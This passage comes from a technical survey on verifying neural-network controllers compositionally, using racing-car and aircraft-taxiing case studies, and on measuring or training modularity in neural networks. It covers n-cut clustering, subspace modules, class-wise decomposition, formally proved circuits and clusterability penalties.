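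A verifier for such a system computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the car could reach by a given time. As with interval bounds in a deep network, this set includes more and more unreachable states as the calculation continues, so a single proof for a whole lap is infeasible. Ivanov and colleagues therefore divided tracks into five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. Each kind has a pre-region, the set of states in which the car may enter, and a post-region, the set in which it must leave. A state consists of two position coordinates, heading and speed.

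They then proved two conditions.

1. From every state in a segment's pre-region, the car reaches the post-region without touching a wall.
2. Every state in a segment's post-region lies in the pre-region of whichever segment comes next.

The first condition ensures that a car starting in a segment's pre-region reaches the end of that segment safely, and the second ensures that it is then in the next segment's pre-region, so the argument repeats. This is the assume-guarantee rule applied to stages of a task. Ivanov and colleagues checked the second condition for every pair of segment kinds, so the proof covers tracks of any length built from the five kinds.

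The regions are small. On a track 1.5 metres wide, the computed pre-region runs from 75 to 83 cm from the left wall and from 0 to 24 cm past the start of the segment. The heading may be off by up to about a quarter of a degree, and the speed must be exactly 2.4 metres per second. The post-region of the 90-degree right turn is the same box at the far end, rotated by 90 degrees, so the uncertainty doesn't grow from segment to segment. In most chains of layers, it did. Because the controller keeps steering the car back towards the same line, later segments are no harder to verify than the first.

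### Training for proofs that join

Ivanov and colleagues trained only two steering networks, one for each right turn. For left turns they mirrored the sensor readings and the steering, and on straights they reused the network for the 90-degree turn. Each steering network has two hidden layers of 64 units, although the paper's appendix gives 32. Six more networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, identify the current segment from the LiDAR readings.

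The steering networks were trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to earn more reward. The reward went up for every safe step and down for crashes. It also went down with distance from the middle of the lane, which shaped the interface between segments, because a car that leaves one segment near the middle is in a good position to enter the next.

An algorithm then searched for the regions by running simulations from random starting points in candidate boxes. If a run crashed, the box had to exclude its starting point. If a run was safe, the post-region had to contain its end point whenever the pre-region contained its starting point. The algorithm looked for the smallest boxes that satisfied all these constraints and passed them to the verifier, because a finite number of simulations cannot prove anything about the other points in a box.

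If the search finds no boxes, or the verifier can't prove a segment, the method fails for the whole controller. The engineers then change the reward or the initial regions and try again. Ivanov and colleagues retried three or four times with different rewards before the proof succeeded. A failed proof doesn't show that the car would crash, because the verifier's set is larger than the true one.

For comparison, Ivanov and colleagues trained single LiDAR networks, with 64, 128 or 256 units per layer, to drive one complete track. None finished a lap safely. They concede that a larger network or another reward might have worked, so this is evidence that dividing the task makes training easier, but it doesn't show that a single network can't do it.

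### The cost of the proof

The car moves 24 cm between two steering updates, so it may be that far into a new segment before the networks can react. To cover this delay, Ivanov and colleagues split the pre-region for each turn into 1,000 pieces, each half a centimetre square, and verified them separately. They also ran an easier version that ignores the delay.

| Segment | Pieces, with delay | Average hours per piece | Pieces, without delay | Average hours per piece |
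|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right | 1,000 | 5.80 | 20 | 2.18 |
| 90-degree left | 1,000 | 7.08 | 20 | 2.38 |
| 120-degree right | 1,000 | 12.22 | 20 | 2.97 |
| 120-degree left | 1,000 | 11.41 | 20 | 2.87 |

The four turns with the delay add up to about 36,500 hours of computation, or 19 days if the 80-core machine ran one piece per core without a break. Without the delay, the total is 208 hours. Straights took much less computation. For these, the proof shows that the car settles into a narrow set of states and keeps returning to it, so the result holds for straights of any length above a minimum.

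Computing bounds through the neural networks took only about 5% of the verification time for the turns. Much of the rest came from the LiDAR sensor, because a ray may hit either of two walls depending on the car's exact position, and the verifier has to follow both cases. When Ivanov and colleagues gave the controller the car's true position instead of LiDAR readings, the total computation time for the two right turns fell from about 18,000 hours to less than four, and the pre-region widened from 8 cm to 30 cm.

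At the start of a sharp turn, the corner may be out of the sensor's range, so the turn looks like a straight and the system may pick the wrong steering network. Ivanov and colleagues allow for such mistakes by verifying each segment with all the networks in place, which makes the guarantee stronger but less modular. If an engineer retrains the 120-degree network, the proofs for other segments may no longer hold. If a proof fails, the engineer can tell which segment it was for, but not which network is at fault.

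In simulation, the controller completed three example tracks. It sometimes misidentified a segment from far away and corrected the error closer to the turn. Ivanov and colleagues report no runs on a physical car. The LiDAR in their model returns exact distances, so the guarantee doesn't cover sensor noise or an attacker who alters the readings.

### An assumption in place of a camera network

LiDAR distances follow from simple geometry, but there is no known equation for what a camera will record on a wet evening. The 2018 braking example by Păsăreanu and colleagues avoids this problem by leaving the camera network out of the main proof. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle starts from the network's output, "red", so an engineer can check it with an ordinary model checker, a program that explores all the states of a finite model.

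The traffic-light example is an illustration, and the paper reports no proof for an actual network of that kind. Păsăreanu and colleagues' proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that uses 45 small networks of 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes as inputs the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading and the two speeds, and outputs one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong right". The verifier proved 177 regions of the input space safe. In 125 of them the network always gives the correct advice, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong answer. The analysis also found inputs for which the network advises "strong right" when there is no conflict. The proofs cover only the networks and don't guarantee that two drones will avoid a collision.

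In the braking example, a run-time monitor has to cover every input outside the proved regions. Păsăreanu and colleagues also allow engineers to test or simulate a component instead of verifying it, which gives only empirical evidence about that component.

### Taxiing by camera

A later case uses TaxiNet, a 24-layer network from an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From a camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) requires the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction.

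The analysis left the camera and the network, TaxiNet, out of the model and let the estimates take any value. An algorithm then computed the weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe, which rules out only the sequences of estimates that could lead to a violation. With three possible positions and three headings, the assumption is a state machine with seven states and took 0.08 seconds to compute. With 101 positions, it has 301 states and took 82 seconds. TaxiNet's size does not affect these figures because the analysis does not depend on the network's internals.

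The assumption allows harmless errors. Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right. The network may report this correctly, or it may report that the aircraft is central but pointing right, or on the right but pointing straight. The controller turns left in all three cases. A requirement on the network alone would probably have been to report the exact position.

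Nobody proved that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues call such a proof infeasible. They use the assumption as a run-time monitor that aborts the operation when a sequence of estimates breaks it. A model checker confirmed that the modelled aircraft with this monitor never violates the two limits. To estimate how often the monitor would abort the operation, they measured the network's errors on 11,108 images. The monitor keeps the modelled aircraft within the limits partly by stopping the operation, and the probability of an abort rises towards 1 as the aircraft taxis for longer, although it rises more slowly with a more accurate version of the network.

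Another weakness is that the monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position and must work it out from the sequence of commands. This is possible in the model because the aircraft starts from a known position and responds to each command in exactly one way, assumptions under which it could also taxi without a camera. A real aircraft might drift in the wind, which would make the monitor's record wrong.

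*NNLander-VeriF* (2022) includes the camera in the proof for an aircraft landing system. It rewrites an idealised pinhole camera as a ReLU network with hand-set weights and verifies it together with the controller. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, this approach doesn't scale to large networks. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested Boeing's taxiing system in a flight simulator and used the results to retrain the network. This removed several kinds of failure but proved nothing about inputs they hadn't tested.

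### Measured error rates for each condition

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) replaces TaxiNet with a table of how often it makes each mistake. It uses separate tables for bright and dark images because the network estimates the heading correctly for 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. A model checker computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the safe range during a stretch of 20 time steps. The figures below are for two stretches in a row and assume a probability of at least 90% that the aircraft starts on the line and pointing straight.

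| Lighting | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table hides the fact that the system is fairly reliable in good light and very unreliable in the dark.

Stretches also combine by a general rule. Suppose some condition on the starting position limits the probability of failure in one stretch to $\epsilon$, and still holds at the end of any stretch in which the aircraft didn't fail. The probability of failure over $k$ stretches is then at most

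$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^k.$$

Watson and colleagues found such a condition for any mixture of bright and dark, with $\epsilon = 0.306$. This gives a bound of 52% for two stretches and 84% for five. The rule is sound, but its guarantee is very weak because the network is so unreliable.

They also applied the method to a simplified F1/10 car that moves on a grid and uses a different LiDAR network. From a good start, the failure probability was at most 6.9% for four right turns in a row and at most 33.8% for four left turns. The car never failed on straights. For an arbitrary mixture of all three segment types, the smallest $\epsilon$ they found was 0.74. These results show how much a guarantee for arbitrary tracks depends on the worst segment. They don't contradict Ivanov and colleagues' proof, which concerns another model and other networks.

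All these probabilities depend on the accuracy of the tables. The method assumes that the network's errors depend only on the lighting and the aircraft's approximate position, so it treats each new image as an independent draw from the table. But consecutive frames from a real camera look much alike, so a network that misreads one is likely to misread the next. Watson and colleagues advise taking the computed probabilities "with a grain of salt".

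### Subtasks with a required success rate

A system of learned policies can also divide a required probability of success among its parts. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that must reach the goal in a labyrinth with a probability of at least 0.95. Some rooms contain lava, and touching it ends the task. A separate policy learns to cross each room, and a high-level plan chooses the route.

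Each policy has a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit and a minimum probability of success $p$. Every exit state of a policy must be an entry state of every policy that can follow it. Neary and colleagues prove that if each policy meets its own minimum $p$ from all of its entry states, the whole system succeeds with at least the probability calculated from the high-level plan.

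Suppose the route crosses three rooms. An optimiser looks for the smallest requirements that still give 0.95 overall, about 0.983 for each room, since $0.983^3 \approx 0.95$. If the first policy uses up its training budget and reaches only 0.97, the optimiser raises the requirement for the other two to about 0.990. If it reaches only 0.94, no route through that room can meet the target, so the plan must use a different route. When no route is left, the method reports that the task is infeasible. This is more flexible than Ivanov and colleagues' procedure, where engineers must return to training if one segment is unproved.

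In the labyrinth experiments of an earlier version, *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), the system learned to meet its specification without training the policies it didn't need. In a later experiment, Neary and colleagues reused trained policies in a new environment. Before the robot had moved there, the method correctly predicted that the combined policies would meet the target.

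Neary and colleagues estimate each policy's success rate by running it repeatedly, so the theorem's inputs are uncertain even though the theorem itself is exact. Even from a single starting state, an engineer would need about 175 runs without a failure to be 95% confident of a success rate above 0.983. The theorem also requires the policy to achieve that rate from its worst entry state, which random starts may miss. The 0.95 is therefore a statistical estimate and gives weaker assurance than the proof for the racing car.

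### Conditions with physical meaning

Division works better in these systems than inside an image classifier mainly because engineers can write down the conditions at the interfaces. "Between 75 and 83 cm from the left wall" means the same thing on every track and can be checked with a tape measure, whereas the features in a hidden layer have no agreed meaning. The racing car's interface also has only four numbers, so it is feasible to split it into a thousand small boxes. This would be infeasible for a layer with hundreds of values.

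The racing car's networks are tiny, which also helped. Ivanov and colleagues had no working single network to verify for comparison, so their results can't separate the benefit of dividing the task from the benefit of using small networks.

Zheng and colleagues argue that contracts are insufficient if the interface doesn't preserve the meaning on which they depend. Physical units alone don't ensure this. For example, TaxiNet might output +3 for 3 metres to the right while the controller treats positive numbers as left. The message would have the correct format and lie within the permitted range, but the aircraft would steer off the taxiway. Zheng and colleagues therefore want engineers to verify every translation between representations. The racing-car proof includes one such check, since it converts the coordinates at the end of each segment into those of the next before comparing the regions.

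When the learned part can't be verified, Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches control from the learned controller to a simpler, verified one when safety is in doubt. They warn that some properties can't be monitored because they depend on future events or on physical states that no sensor measures. Thresholds that engineers set by testing also don't provide formal guarantees.

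Estimating physical quantities from raw images remains the hard problem. In the TaxiNet studies, everything after the estimate has a usable model, but the claim that the estimate is good enough depends on a monitor or on measured error rates. Producing the estimate is an image-recognition task, so certifying it involves all the difficulties of certifying an image classifier.

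## Measurements of whether ordinary networks divide into modules

Engineers chose the modules in the control systems before training. A network trained end-to-end might also divide into modules on its own, and the chain of budgets would apply to those modules too. Studies since 2020 have found some modular structure, but the divisions are either weak or hard for a verifier to use.

### Cutting a network's graph

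The simplest way to look for modules is to examine the weights. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) introduced a method for doing this, and the paper that replaced it, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), extended the method to larger networks. The method represents the network as a graph of neurons, where the strength of the connection between two neurons in adjacent layers is the absolute value of the weight between them. The researchers then look for clusters, which are groups of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak ones to the rest.

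To measure how good a division into $k$ clusters is, they use the normalised cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{strength of the connections leaving cluster } i}{\text{strength of all connections, added up over the neurons in cluster } i}.$$

Suppose neurons A and C are in one layer and B and D are in the next. A–B and C–D have strength 4, and C–B has strength 2. If the clusters are {A, B} and {C, D}, only C–B runs between clusters. A's connections add up to 4 and B's to 6, so the term for {A, B} is 2/10. The term for {C, D} is also 2/10, so the n-cut is 0.4. If the clusters are {A, C} and {B, D}, every connection runs between clusters, so the n-cut is 2, the maximum for two clusters.

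Finding the best division is NP-hard, so the researchers use an approximate method called spectral clustering. They compare the result with untrained networks to see whether training changed anything, and with copies of the trained network that have each layer's weights shuffled to see whether the arrangement of the weights matters. The shuffled copies are useful because a few large weights among many small ones can form clusters by chance.

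The 2020 experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. After training, the researchers pruned 90% of the weights, divided each network into four clusters and compared it with 320 shuffled copies. Some networks were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons.

| Data | Dropout | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
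|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Untrained networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45, so training and pruning together made the networks more clustered. But an n-cut of 1.84 for four clusters means that, on average, 46% of a cluster's connection strength leads out of it, compared with 51% after shuffling. The researchers describe the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". On CIFAR-10 without dropout, half of the networks were less clustered than all of their shuffled copies.

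Filan and colleagues found a clearer effect in six large image classifiers trained on ImageNet, which were reliably more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller convolutional networks were mixed. A VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 was typically no more clustered than its shuffled copies unless training included both dropout and pruning.

A network's clusters may not correspond to separate subtasks. In one of the 2020 experiments, networks memorised random labels for 3,000 images of random noise. Their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST without dropout, even though a random labelling has no subtasks. Networks that failed to learn random labels were mostly no more clustered than their shuffled copies. Learning therefore seems to produce clusters whether or not the task has subtasks.

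The n-cut is also a poor measure of how easy a cluster is to certify. Multiplying every weight by ten would leave the n-cut unchanged, but the maximum factor by which each layer can amplify a change in its input would rise tenfold.

### Modules after a change of coordinates

Dividing a network into groups of whole neurons can miss modules that are spread across the same neurons. Suppose one neuron in the sign classifier outputs colour plus shape and another outputs colour minus shape. Removing either neuron damages information about both colour and shape. But the sum of the two outputs depends only on colour and their difference only on shape, so using the sum and difference as coordinates separates the two kinds of information.

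Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for divisions into modules at three levels. The strictest allows only regrouping neurons, the next allows any rotation of the coordinates, and the loosest allows any invertible linear map. At each level, they trained a map to split a layer's values into a part for function A, a part for function B and a remainder.

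For recurrent networks, which process an input step by step, Saha and colleagues tested the split by setting one part to zero at every step. In one experiment, networks judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, with 87.2% accuracy on each. With the loosest kind of map, removing the motion part cut accuracy on motion to 50.8% and on colour to 83.6%. Removing the colour part cut accuracy on colour to 55.8% and on motion to 84.6%. Their score is the smaller intended drop minus the larger side effect, here 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Regroupings and rotations scored close to zero.

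In another experiment, networks with 256 units learned eleven tasks. For two unrelated tasks, one type of network scored 0.00 when divided by unit, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a linear map.

A flexible enough map could create a division that isn't there, so Saha and colleagues tested for this on the motion and colour networks. Random maps that stretched the coordinates by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. In the eleven-task networks, pairs of tasks that share a computation never scored above 0.052. These low scores are good evidence that the divisions are real, but the divisions are not complete. Removing the remainder cut accuracy on both motion and colour to about 72%, so both functions also rely on something outside their own parts.

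The evidence is weaker for vision and language models, where Saha and colleagues checked which images or sentences lie close together in each part. For Swin-Base, a vision transformer, an image's neighbours in the "style" part shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the "content" part. The ratio was only 1.1 when each part had to consist of whole neurons. ResNets showed little separation at any level. Saha and colleagues removed parts only from the recurrent networks and left the equivalent test on vision models to future work, although their abstract describes these results as dissociation "under subspace ablation".

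Certifying such modules would be difficult. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so in the example with colour and shape it would mix the two again at the next step. Converting a budget into the new coordinates and back can also loosen it by as much as the map's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. This number was around 10,000 in some of the runs on Swin-Base. Rotations have a condition number of 1, but they widen boxes, as the example with the two rotated squares showed.

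### A definition of a divisible network

In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) proposed a three-condition test for whether a trained classifier can be divided into one component per class. They argue that accuracy is too weak a criterion because equally accurate classifiers can behave differently near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input changes the label.

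1. Agreement: the recombined components give a different label from the original network on at most 10% of inputs near the decision boundary.
2. Separation: for any two components, the number of units they share, divided by the number that at least one of them uses, is at most 0.5.
3. Reduction: each component has at least 30% fewer units than the original.

The second and third conditions rule out trivial answers, such as calling several copies of the whole network its modules.

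Their procedure, SAVED, has four stages. It first makes one copy of the network for each class. The copy for class $k$ outputs the score for $k$ and the highest score among the other classes. The final label is the class whose copy gives its own class the highest score. At this point, the copies together give the same labels as the original network.

The second stage creates inputs close to the decision boundary. An attack changes an input until the network labels it differently. The procedure then repeatedly halves the line segment between the original and altered inputs, each time keeping the half whose endpoints have different labels.

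The third stage keeps each copy's weights fixed and trains a mask that switches off half of its units. The training rewards masks that preserve the copy's decisions on the original data and the new boundary inputs. The last stage recombines the masked copies and checks the three conditions.

### One pass and several failures

Lee and colleagues applied the procedure to a small version of the language model BERT on two datasets. On DBPedia-14, which has 14 categories of text, the division passed. The recombined network disagreed with the original on 5.2% of near-boundary inputs, or 6.4% after allowing for sampling error. The largest overlap between two components was 0.36, and every component had lost half its units. On AG News, with four categories, the overlap was similar (0.40), but the disagreement was 21%, so the division failed.

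Two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a ResNet and a vision transformer, also failed. Masks that kept the components distinct changed too many labels near the decision boundary. Masks on individual weights sometimes preserved the labels, but only when the components were almost identical.

Lee and colleagues also ran other pruning methods on DBPedia-14.

| Method | Near-boundary disagreement | Largest overlap |
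|---|---|---|
| Learned masks, all units starting equal | 5.2% | 0.36 |
| Learned masks, starting from the largest weights | 12.7% | 0.92 |
| Wanda, removing single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 |
| Wanda, removing whole units | 38.0% | 0.99 |
| Mutual information, removing whole units | 34.9% | 0.87 |

Wanda, a standard pruning method, removes weights that are small or that act on weak signals. When it removed individual weights, it preserved the network's behaviour better than the learned masks did. But it kept almost the same weights for every class, so the 14 "components" were nearly identical copies of one pruned network. Wanda therefore didn't divide the network into modules, which can't be seen from the 1% disagreement alone.

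Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can be divided into modules and vision models can't, because language models keep the information about each class in a few units specific to that class. The evidence is weak, since only one of the four combinations of model and dataset passed, and one of the failures was with BERT, which is a language transformer.

### Weaknesses in the DBPedia-14 result

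The learned masks, with an overlap of 0.36, are about as distinct as random ones. Two masks that each kept a random half of the units would have a quarter of all units in common and use three quarters between them, for an overlap of 0.33. Each class may have its own units, or the network may have so much spare capacity that many different halves work. Training two masks for the same class from different random starts could help distinguish these explanations. If those masks also overlapped by only a third, the low overlap between classes would be a sign of spare capacity.

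Individual components also varied widely around the average. The best disagreed with the original on 1.7% of near-boundary inputs, the median on 6.8% and the worst on 51%. Each component makes a yes-or-no decision, so the worst did about as well as chance. The recombined network still passes because the other 13 components can make up for the error. This is a serious problem for modular verification or repair, because an engineer who studied that component would learn little about how the original network handles its class.

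Another problem is that Lee and colleagues can't compute each input's distance from the boundary, so they use the margin, which is the highest score minus the second highest, and test on the fifth of the inputs with the smallest margins. But a small margin doesn't always mean a small distance. For example, if two inputs both have a margin of 1, but the margin shrinks by 10 per unit of distance around the first and by 0.1 around the second, the first is 0.1 from the boundary and the second is 10 away. On an easy dataset, the fifth with the smallest margins may include many inputs that are far from any boundary.

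Lee and colleagues present a theorem that the disagreement measured on low-margin inputs is probably close to the true disagreement near the boundary. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a random sample's average is likely to be from the average of its population. But the sample is drawn from low-margin inputs, while the theorem is about inputs a short distance from the boundary, and the inequality doesn't connect the two groups. The allowance of 1.15 percentage points corresponds to a sample of about 14,000 and covers only chance variation among low-margin inputs. The procedure as printed also learns and tests the masks on the same dataset, but the inequality applies only if the masks are tested on a fresh sample.

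Lee and colleagues say in their introduction that dividing a network "significantly improves the scalability" of analysis for verification, but they report no verification runs and leave the question to future work. There are reasons to doubt the claim. Fourteen components of half the original size have seven times as many units in total. The components all receive the same input, and the label depends on comparing their scores, so a verifier that handled each one separately would have to combine the right component's lowest score with every rival's highest, even if no single input produces both. A certificate for the recombined network also wouldn't apply to the original, because the two disagree on some of the inputs that matter most.

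### Circuits proved to match the whole network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced this kind of sampling with proof. They looked for circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons or filters that reproduce its behaviour on some inputs when all the other units output zero. Let $f$ be the network, $f_C$ the circuit and $c$ the correct label of an image $x$. They require

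$$|f(z)_c - f_C(z)_c| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within the budget } \varepsilon \text{ of } x.$$

To prove this, they join the network and the circuit at the input into one larger network that outputs both sets of scores. An ordinary verifier can then bound the difference between the two sets. The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one unit at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the match.

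For comparison, they ran the same search but checked the match only on the sampled images, then used the verifier to count how many of the resulting circuits matched throughout the budget. Each circuit covers three images. The taxiway network is much smaller than Boeing's TaxiNet.

| Data | Units in network | Units in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that match throughout | Units in proved circuit | Time per proved circuit |
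|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Taxiway images | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

On every dataset, more than half of the sampled circuits failed, although each had matched the network on its own images. The proved circuits needed only one to three more units on average, but the search took minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

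These circuits are valid only for very small changes to a few images, and larger changes required almost the whole network. On MNIST, raising the allowed change from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average size of the proved circuits from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 units, and none of the sampled circuits matched. On the taxiway images, doubling the allowed change to 0.01 left 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit.

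The condition is also loose enough that the circuit and the network can give different labels. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, their scores for the correct label may differ by up to 2, and their other scores may differ by any amount. Hadad and colleagues also tried a stricter condition that requires the winning label to stay the same.

Another of their guarantees is closer to containment. It fixes the image and lets the units outside the circuit take any values they could take on inputs within a given region. The correct label's score must stay within the tolerance. On CIFAR-10, the circuits that met this condition contained 65.6 of the 72 filters on average, so only about six filters could vary in this way without moving the score outside the tolerance. On MNIST, the circuits contained 17 of 31 neurons.

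This method doesn't reduce the computation needed for certification, because the verifier has to analyse the whole network and the circuit together. It could help with failure localisation by showing which units are enough to produce an output. But removing units one at a time can leave unnecessary ones in place. If a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x$, removing either ReLU changes the output for positive $x$, but removing both doesn't. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search avoids this problem if the circuit also has to work for all values of the removed units over a large enough region, and if the network can produce every mixture of those values.

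More than one circuit may also reproduce a network's output. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two binary inputs and six units, in which the network outputs 1 if an odd number of units are on. The whole network reproduces the second input. The first unit copies that input, so it does this alone. The second unit copies the first input and the fourth is on when the inputs differ, so together they also reproduce the second input. These two circuits share no units and both match the network exactly, so an engineer who found one couldn't conclude that the units outside it play no part.

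## Experiments that train one network to form separate modules

Networks trained end-to-end divide poorly into modules, so several research teams have changed how they train a single network. They add a penalty, a rule about which data may change which weights, or competition between groups of units. These methods often produce groups that interact less, but the groups don't always perform different functions. Nobody appears to have published robustness certificates or tests with adversarial examples for any of the resulting networks.

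### A reward for weight inside clusters

Filan and colleagues had already trained small fully connected networks to be more clustered, with little loss of accuracy. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, obtained modular networks for many simple tasks with a method modelled on the brain. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a simpler measure. They divide a layer's inputs and outputs into $k$ clusters of equal size and compute the share of the squared weight that stays inside a cluster:

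$$C = \frac{\text{sum of } W_{ij}^2 \text{ over pairs } i, j \text{ in the same cluster}}{\text{sum of } W_{ij}^2 \text{ over all pairs } i, j}.$$

Take the four neurons from the n-cut example, with A and C in one layer, B and D in the next, and the clusters {A, B} and {C, D}. The weights are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the rows are A and C and the columns are B and D. Only the 2, from C to B, runs between clusters, so $C = (16 + 16)/(16 + 4 + 16) \approx 0.89$. If training halves that weight, $C$ rises to $32/33 \approx 0.97$. A layer whose weights are all about the same size scores $1/k$, because only one connection in $k$ stays inside a cluster.

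The best two clusters that Golechha and colleagues found in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a clusterability $C$ of about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. They then added a multiple of $C$ to the training loss. Training minimises the loss, so this term needs a minus sign for $C$ to rise. The February 2025 text has a minus sign where it introduces the loss but a plus sign where it lists the training steps. The plus sign would push weight out of the clusters. It is probably a misprint, since clusterability did rise, but anyone repeating the experiment should check the sign.

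In Pythia-70m, a small language model, the training raised its own measure of clustering, $C$, from 0.24 to 0.97 for four clusters after two passes through the fine-tuning data. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 perfectly with every component completely clustered, and it seems to have used the same algorithm as an ordinary network.

A score of 0.97 makes the clusters seem more separate than they are, because it counts squared weights. If 3.4% of the squared weight runs between clusters, the square root of that share is 18%. The square root of a matrix's summed squared weights is an upper bound on how much the matrix can stretch a change. For a layer whose squared weights add up to 100, a change of length 1 in one cluster's inputs could therefore move the other clusters' outputs by at most about 1.8. This is a sound containment bound for one layer and takes little compute,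 but Golechha and colleagues don't use their measure this way.

### Switching clusters on and off

Golechha and colleagues ran two tests to find out what each cluster does. In the "on" test, they kept one cluster and set the outputs of the others to zero, which shows whether that cluster is sufficient for a class. In the "off" test, they removed only that cluster, which shows whether it is necessary.

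In a network trained for clusterability on CIFAR-10, one of the four clusters was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. Another contributed the most to recognising ships and also helped with aeroplanes and birds. The control, an ordinary network divided into clusters, also had clusters that specialised in particular classes. Training for clusterability made the clusters more separate but not more specialised.

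Golechha, Cope and Schoots had been more optimistic in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (2024), but Golechha withdrew the paper in July 2025.

The accuracy figures also look too high. The clustered network has only one convolutional layer, yet it reportedly classifies over 95% of the images in every class correctly. The far larger VGG16 reaches about 92% on CIFAR-10. The 95% is probably accuracy on the training images, so the tests may only show which clusters memorised which images.

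The experiments on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, are poor evidence for or against specialisation because the reported findings are hard to reconcile. According to the main text, for most test items one or two clusters of the modular model can each make the prediction alone, whereas in the ordinary model three or four can do so for many items. The appendix gives the opposite interpretation of the same counts, in which three clusters of the modular model can each handle many items alone. Another experiment found that no single cluster of the modular model was enough for about 80% of items. In Gemma, a more recent language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialised with either kind of training, and the modular version performed worse.

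### Smaller circuits

The clearer benefit of clustering is smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues pruned the CIFAR-10 networks separately for each class, removing every connection the class didn't need. The circuits left in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters than those in the clustered one. An engineer investigating why the clustered network misclassifies trucks would therefore have less to examine.

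The penalty removed too few weights to explain this directly. Golechha and colleagues count 1,024 connections between clusters, out of 271,424 parameters. But four equal clusters in a 64-by-64 layer have 1,024 connections inside them and 3,072 between them, which is still only about 1% of the network's parameters. The explanation may be that 262,144 of the parameters feed into 64 neurons, so if a class can do without one of those neurons, pruning can remove 4,096 weights at once.

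They also argue that clustering simplifies the function a network computes. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear in each, and a verifier may have to check each region separately. Their formula adds up the modules' regions, but in the whole network the numbers of regions multiply, because any region of one module can occur with any region of another. If two modules each divide their own input into three regions, together they divide the pair of inputs into nine. Adding the modules' regions is correct only if a verifier can check each module alone, as in the example where 40 undecided ReLUs became two groups of 20. This requires clusters that stay separate through several layers. Golechha and colleagues explain how to line up the clusters of successive layers, but apply their measure to one weight matrix at a time.

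### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, give the parts different jobs from the start. The developer decides which parts of the network may learn from each training example. In ordinary training, an error signal travels backwards from the loss $L$ to every unit. Gradient routing multiplies the signal on each connection by a factor $\alpha$ that depends on the example:

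$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v},$$

where $v$ is a unit and the sum covers the units $u$ that it feeds. With every $\alpha$ equal to 1, this is ordinary training. A factor of 0 blocks the signal.

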